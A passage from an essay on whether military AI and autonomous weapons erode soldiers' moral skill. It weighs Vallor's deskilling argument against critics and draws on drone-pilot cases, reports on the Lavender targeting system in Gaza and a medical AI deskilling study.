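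In another version, the militia leader was angry. Trainees tried harder to calm things down and reported more empathy, but observers also more often rated their behaviour as condescending, insulting or threatening. An instructor could point out that gap between intention and conduct the same evening. Expertise depends on such correction, and war is a poor place to get it because an army can't stop, repeat and review a firefight as it can an exercise.

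None of these experiments tested whether trainees later decided better in the field. Thompson and colleagues say the effect of scenario training on ethical decisions is under-researched. They are building an immersive virtual-reality system, partly because live exercises take so much time and money, but they are unsure whether what people learn in virtual reality will transfer or last. Virtual reality could also help researchers measure the effects of training better. Koedijk, Landman and colleagues (2026), in *A virtual reality test to evaluate dismounted soldiers’ cognitive and psychomotor performance*, had 32 Dutch marines and soldiers clear rooms in virtual reality and counted their errors in deciding whether to shoot. The test only assesses soldiers, but researchers could use one like it before and after a course.

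### Vallor's remedies

Vallor thinks abandoning automated warfare altogether might be ideal, but she doubts that armies would give up such useful methods. In the 2013 paper, she prefers to automate only where human judgment is consistently and gravely inadequate and leads to morally intolerable errors. Soldiers would keep making all other decisions, and armies would keep expecting them to decide well.

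Defence against incoming rockets would probably qualify for automation under Vallor's rule, since no person can react in time. House searches are harder to classify. Soldiers who have just lost a friend sometimes commit terrible wrongs there, which is an argument for automation, but restraint also most needs practice in those situations. Her rule sets no threshold for how bad human judgment has to be before an army should stop trying to improve it. It also relies on experience carrying over from one task to another, because soldiers would learn from the decisions they keep and then supervise machines in the ones they give up. If moral skill can carry over between tasks, some of it may carry over from training exercises too.

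Vallor also proposes using AI for moral upskilling. Software could alert soldiers to morally important features of the battlefield, or give them feedback on how well their habits match the norms of honour, courage and restraint, while leaving the decisions to them. But Elke Schwarz argues in *Silicon Valley Goes to War* (2021) that military personnel who work through digital interfaces come to reason about ethics in terms of speed and optimisation, and so become less able to act as moral agents. On her view, even software that only informs soldiers could deskill them.

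In *Robots in the moral loop*, Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues (2025) tested how much an artificial adviser can sway future officers. For three months, 62 US cadets worked through command-and-control exercises, 41 with a robot assistant and 21 with a human one. Each cadet then considered a hypothetical war and chose among five outcomes, ranging from saving all the civilians, with 6 million deaths, to saving all the soldiers, with 4 million deaths. Thirty cadets changed their answers when the assistant recommended minimising total deaths, and 28 of those 30 changed them again when it then recommended minimising civilian deaths. The robot was about as persuasive as the human.

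Being so easily swayed would be worrying in a supervisor, but the experiment is only a rough test of Vallor's idea. The assistant told cadets what to choose, while she wants software to inform people who then choose for themselves. The cadets averaged 19 years old and faced a single dilemma. Because every cadet received advice, the experiment cannot show whether some changed their answers only because they were asked again. The cadets also didn't simply follow the advice. About a third ended up protecting civilians more than they had at the start, and only one protected them less. Tossell and colleagues recommend that advisers set out competing values side by side, which is closer to what Vallor wants.

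Vallor's suggestion about feedback looks more promising for teaching. After a month of patrols, software might show a sergeant that her squad raises its weapons sooner in one district than in others, and she could ask the squad why. The soldiers would still make every decision, and they would get the regular correction that combat seldom provides. But someone would first have to specify for the software which decisions were good, so an army would need to build such a system while it still had people able to judge.

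## Whether automation removes moral practice or changes it

Vallor's remedies are worth adopting only if automation would take moral practice away from soldiers. The theologian Nigel Biggar doubts that it would. In *An Ethic of Military Uses of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), he argues that different weapons and different military jobs require different virtues, and he calls drone pilots "differently skilled, not de-skilled". A drone pilot in Arizona won't develop the physical courage of an infantryman. But pain, fear and anger are less likely to distort the pilot's judgment, and the pilot will gain prudence, Biggar's word for practical wisdom, by making repeated decisions.

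This reply concedes a good deal to Vallor. Biggar's pilots become prudent because they keep deciding whom to attack, which is how Vallor says people acquire prudence. He says that weapons that decide for themselves when to strike cannot exercise prudence and that armies should expect them to act imprudently. He would allow them only in grave circumstances, and he wants whoever launches them to fully confront the worst case. He doesn't say how those people would learn to weigh such a risk if machines had made most of the earlier decisions.

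His reply works better for weapons that take over only part of a decision. Israel's Harpy drone circles over an area and can strike without human approval, but a person has already chosen the kind of target, such as enemy radars. That choice takes judgment, since a planner has to consider whether the radars in a district stand beside apartment blocks. Planners might get better at such judgments while operators get less practice at judging individual targets.

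Guha and Galliott (2023), in *Autonomous Systems and Moral De-Skilling*, agree that the question is important but doubt that deskilling is an adequate or even appropriate concept for studying it. They also object that writers on the subject treat "the warrior" and "the soldier" as the same, and that the worry rests on a highly speculative picture of autonomous weapons.

The words "warrior" and "soldier" suggest different losses. A warrior, in the usual sense, fights in person and lives by a code of courage, so any weapon that keeps its user out of danger threatens that role. A soldier belongs to an organisation with orders and laws, and may serve honourably for thirty years without firing at anyone. Vallor's argument depends only on the idea of a soldier, because she fears the loss of judgment about force. The charge of speculation is fair for the parts of her 2013 paper about weapons that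 nobody had yet built, but it could be made against any conditional warning. Armies now use software to help choose targets, so researchers can begin to check some of her predictions.

Gökhan Güneysu, a legal scholar at Anadolu University, answers these critics in *Lethal Autonomous Weapons and the Rise of Violence Without Moral Restraints*. He argues that Biggar's phrase "differently skilled" does not rule out a loss, because it also describes soldiers whose new skills are at a lower level. He replies to Guha and Galliott that deskilling is well documented in civilian work, including nursing, and that it would be only natural for the same to happen in armies.

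Güneysu is right about Biggar's phrase. A navigator who gives up the sextant for satellite navigation is differently skilled, and the lost skill matters only when the signal fails. Similarly, an officer might become very good at spotting a faulty sensor but worse at judging whether hitting a target justifies killing the people around it. This is a loss to the army only if it still needs the old skill, and the human supervisor Vallor describes would need it whenever the machine was wrong.

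His answer to Guha and Galliott is weaker. The civilian record is mixed, as the dispute over Braverman showed, and much of it concerns technical skill. A nurse who loses command of part of her work to new equipment may still judge as well as ever when a patient is too frightened to hear bad news. Like the factory record, such cases show that automation can deskill people, but not that it will deskill soldiers.

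### What drone pilots can still learn

Drones offer a first test because they have kept some combatants far from danger for more than two decades. In *War without virtue?*, Sparrow (2013) argued that pilots who operate Predator and Reaper drones from thousands of kilometres away have little use for four traditional virtues. They need no physical courage because they are not in physical danger. They work with their comrades but do not fight beside them, so they have few chances to show loyalty through sacrifice. They never meet the enemies and civilians whose respect could sustain a sense of honour. Mercy requires compassion for a particular person, and Sparrow doubts that pilots see enough of that person on a screen to feel it. Teams also choose many of the targets, so a pilot may have no say in whether to spare someone.

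Like Vallor, he thinks virtues need regular exercise. He grants that drone pilots are better placed than infantry to pause and consider, but fears that an easier moral life gives them less reason to develop a sense of honour. They might act well without having the character to do so under pressure. His evidence on moral courage, which he calls largely anecdotal, is mixed. Some pilots develop post-traumatic stress disorder, which suggests that killing by drone is hard for them. Other reports describe pilots eager to attack, and instructors who have to remind them that they are killing people, not just "shooting electrons".

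Rebera and Wood (2025), in *Virtues and Rules in War*, reply that Sparrow defines the virtues too narrowly. Soldiers often fear disgrace or letting their comrades down more than they fear death, and a remote pilot can fear these things too. Armies also train people to be loyal to a regiment or a constitution, and people can be loyal to either from a distance. Rebera and Wood think the main moral effect of safety is that people can deliberate better, so armies can fairly expect more of them. A remote operator may have time to work through an estimate of civilian harm and, if an AI system produced it, to ask whether the system is good at such estimates.

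Their best example comes from Ukraine. In 2023, Ukrainian pilots used drones to hunt a Russian draftee, Ruslan Anitin, up and down his trench until he came out, raised his hands and pleaded for his life. The pilots suspected a trap but hesitated to strike. Officers of the 92nd Mechanized Brigade conferred briefly and ordered them to take him prisoner, and a drone guided him to the Ukrainian positions. The pilot who had first made contact with Anitin said he "still felt sorry for him," even though Anitin was an enemy who had killed Ukrainians.

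That is strong evidence against the claim that nobody can feel compassion through a screen, but weaker evidence against the rest of Sparrow's argument. Officers gave the order, which fits his point that an individual pilot may not be free to show mercy. The pilots may also have been at risk, since Rebera and Wood themselves note that Ukrainian drone pilots, unlike a pilot in Nevada, work close enough to the front to be in almost constant danger. And one case cannot show how often pilots notice a man trying to surrender, or how often they fire anyway.

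Having time to deliberate doesn't guarantee good decisions either. Güneysu discusses American "signature strikes" in Pakistan and Afghanistan, in which crews attacked groups of men whose behaviour matched a pattern associated with terrorism, often without knowing who the men were. Several people usually watched the video, some from other locations, which should have made it easier to challenge a mistaken reading. The crews still attacked weddings and other peaceful gatherings. They were safe and could consult colleagues, but they were applying a test under which resembling a terrorist was grounds for being killed. Better deliberation might have led some of them to question the test, though their superiors decided whether to use it.

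In all these cases a person decided whether to fire. The evidence from drones therefore mostly concerns the effects of fighting at a distance, whereas Vallor is mostly concerned with delegating decisions to machines. A pilot who watches a man plead for his life and then has to wait for an order learns a lasting lesson about restraint. If the drone had been an autonomous weapon, no person would have hesitated over whether to fire, and Biggar, following Scharre, doubts that such a weapon could reliably recognise a surrender.

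The same gap limits Rebera and Wood's appeal to history. The Second Lateran Council condemned crossbowmen in 1139, yet soldiers remained capable of courage and mercy through the arrival of rifles, artillery and aircraft. But a crossbowman still chose his target, so centuries of adapting to longer ranges are a poor guide to what happens when soldiers stop making that choice.

### Reasoning at the speed of the software

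AI systems that recommend targets are a closer test, because they take over part of the decision even when a person must approve the attack. Schwarz claims that working with such systems changes how people reason about ethics. She draws on the philosopher Günther Anders, who thought that modern people feel inferior to their machines and begin to judge themselves by machine standards. A targeting system can use only what its designers can turn into data, so it leaves out whatever they can't measure. Its screen presents the rest as something to act on. Schwarz compares this with the red alert on a phone, which its owner learns to expect and answer. An operator who spends years answering such prompts may come to see a moral problem as a task to finish quickly and efficiently.

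She applies this to Ronald Arkin's proposed "ethical governor", software that checks a possible attack against the laws of war and the rules of engagement. The operator sees whether permission is granted or denied, can press a button for more information, and can override a refusal together with a second operator. Schwarz objects that the software would not detect that the system had mistaken a man laying down his weapon for a legitimate target, or that someone had set the acceptable number of civilian deaths too high. An operator who had learned to look for the word "granted" might also miss these errors.

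Vallor's mechanism is plausible, but her support for it comes from phones, video games and commercial software. She admits that there is too little research on military interfaces, and says only that it is "not a stretch" to expect similar effects there. Armies also weighed lives in numbers long before they had AI, so a supervisor who reasons this way may have learned it from military training rather than from automation.

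Schwarz and Vallor also disagree about how quickly people can make good moral judgements. Schwarz describes moral reasoning as slow and opposed to the logic of optimisation, while Vallor thinks people with practice can judge well quickly. If Vallor is right, the habits Schwarz describes would mainly threaten people who are still learning to make such judgements.

### Twenty seconds for each target

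The best-known account of people reviewing AI recommendations in war comes from Gaza. For *‘Lavender’* (2024), Yuval Abraham of the magazine +972 interviewed six Israeli intelligence officers about a system that marks suspected members of the armed wings of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad. By their account, it marked as many as 37,000 people in the first weeks of the war. The army gave officers sweeping approval to adopt the system's lists and did not require them to examine the intelligence behind each name. One officer said that reviewers normally spent about 20 seconds on a target before authorising a bombing, only to check that the person was male. They knew the system was wrong in roughly 10 per cent of cases, which would mean about 3,700 errors if that rate held for the whole list.

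Magzter's *'The Machine Did It Coldly'*, drawing on the Guardian's report of the same testimony, quotes an officer who handled dozens of targets a day and claimed to have "zero added-value as a human, apart from being a stamp of approval". Sixty targets at 20 seconds each would take 20 minutes. Another officer said everyone there had lost people on 7 October 2023, that the machine "did it coldly", and that this made it easier.

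Israel's army, the IDF, rejected this account in a statement to the Guardian, saying that it does not use AI to identify terrorist operatives and that the supposed system is a database for cross-referencing intelligence, not a list of people it may attack. Its directives require analysts to examine each target independently, and its procedures require a separate assessment of expected civilian harm. The directives do not show what officers did in practice. The officers are anonymous, and Fortune (2024) could not verify what they said. The British defence institute RUSI, in *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, points out that outsiders cannot fully verify it without access to the army's systems.

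If the officers' account is accurate, it supports Vallor's premise about supervision. A person had to approve each bombing, which put the reviewers in the loop, where she might expect people to get the most practice. But checking that a target is male doesn't teach a reviewer how to weigh his importance against the lives of the family asleep in the same house.

The officers had only 20 seconds per suspect, though, because commanders wanted many targets and did not ask for a longer review. They could have checked whether a man belonged on the list hours or days before a strike, unlike the operators in her argument about veto windows, who are short of time because the weapon is fast. According to Arab News' *Israeli AI used to identify 37,000 targets in Gaza*, the officers said that several people had previously discussed each target and a legal adviser had signed it off. An army that dropped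 such a procedure could restore it.

Filler (2026), in *Responsibility in Machine Age Warfare*, warns that the most pressing danger is that commanders will choose to let AI systems become a pretext for surrendering their judgment. He is making an argument about responsibility, not reporting how units review targets, but his warning helps separate two failures that look alike from outside. A commander who needs a pretext still has judgment to surrender, while a deskilled commander would have none and might approve the same strike in good faith.

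### Why Gaza does not show deskilling

Güneysu claims more than this evidence supports. He points to Israeli soldiers who mocked the dead and to one who filmed the demolition of a building as a birthday present for his two-year-old daughter. He thinks this conduct, together with the reports about Lavender, justifies the claim that early signs of moral deskilling have appeared among Israeli soldiers.

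He doesn't show that soldiers had lost moral skill, because he offers no evidence of how well they judged before. The officers' memories of discussions and legal advice describe an earlier procedure, and people can follow a careful procedure without much skill of their own. Vallor's mechanism would also take years, but the conduct that Lavender's users described began within weeks of 7 October. Unless they had already relied on such systems for a long time, they can hardly have forgotten how to judge a target so soon.

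Other causes could explain the same conduct. Fortune reports that the army had once reserved such killings for senior operatives it had thoroughly assessed, but relaxed the rule after the attack. Many of the soldiers were grieving or angry. Güneysu himself mentions a long-standing army culture and harsh rules of engagement towards Palestinian crowds, and says that further research must establish how much of the dehumanisation is due to AI. In +972 Magazine's *Why human agency is still central to Israel’s AI-powered warfare*, experts in law and AI warfare attribute the carnage to concerted human decisions.

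His examples also concern different people. Intelligence officers used Lavender, while the soldiers who blew up buildings and filmed themselves were on the ground. Their behaviour might show cruelty or poor discipline, but automation cannot have deprived them of decisions they were still making. The officer who complained of having "zero added-value" evidently understood what a proper review would have involved. Hovd's institutional account, in which an army can make such understanding useless by changing the job, fits this testimony better than a loss of personal skill does.

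### A measured loss of skill

Medicine has produced better evidence that people can lose a skill by working with AI. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (2025), published in The Lancet Gastroenterology and Hepatology, Budzyń and colleagues studied four Polish centres that introduced AI for spotting polyps at the end of 2021. They compared 795 colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before it was introduced with 648 done without it in the three months after. The share of patients in whom doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, fell from 28.4 to 22.4 per cent.

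The study makes a before-and-after comparison, which is missing for Gaza, and a drop of six percentage points in a few months is large. But the study was observational and had no comparison group of doctors who never used the AI, so a heavier workload or a change in the patients could account for some of the fall. The doctors were also experienced, so the study provides little evidence about beginners who have the AI from their first day, the group Vallor has most reason to worry about.

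Finding an adenoma is a perceptual skill with a clear standard of success, because a pathologist can examine the tissue, whereas no laboratory test can confirm that a strike justified the deaths of bystanders. A doctor who overlooks a polyp also still has her sense of what she owes the patient. The closest military equivalent would be an analyst who gets worse at telling a rifle from a shovel in a video. This decline would be dangerous, and moral skill depends partly on such perception, but the analyst might still know how much doubt should stop an attack.

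Experiments on automation bias can show in an afternoon that people defer to a computer, but not that they have lost any ability. The experiment with US cadets and their robot or human assistants comes close to the military case, but the cadets may have deferred to advisers of any kind. To measure deskilling, researchers would have to take the assistant away after the three months of exercises and compare the cadets' unaided decisions with those of cadets who had never had one.
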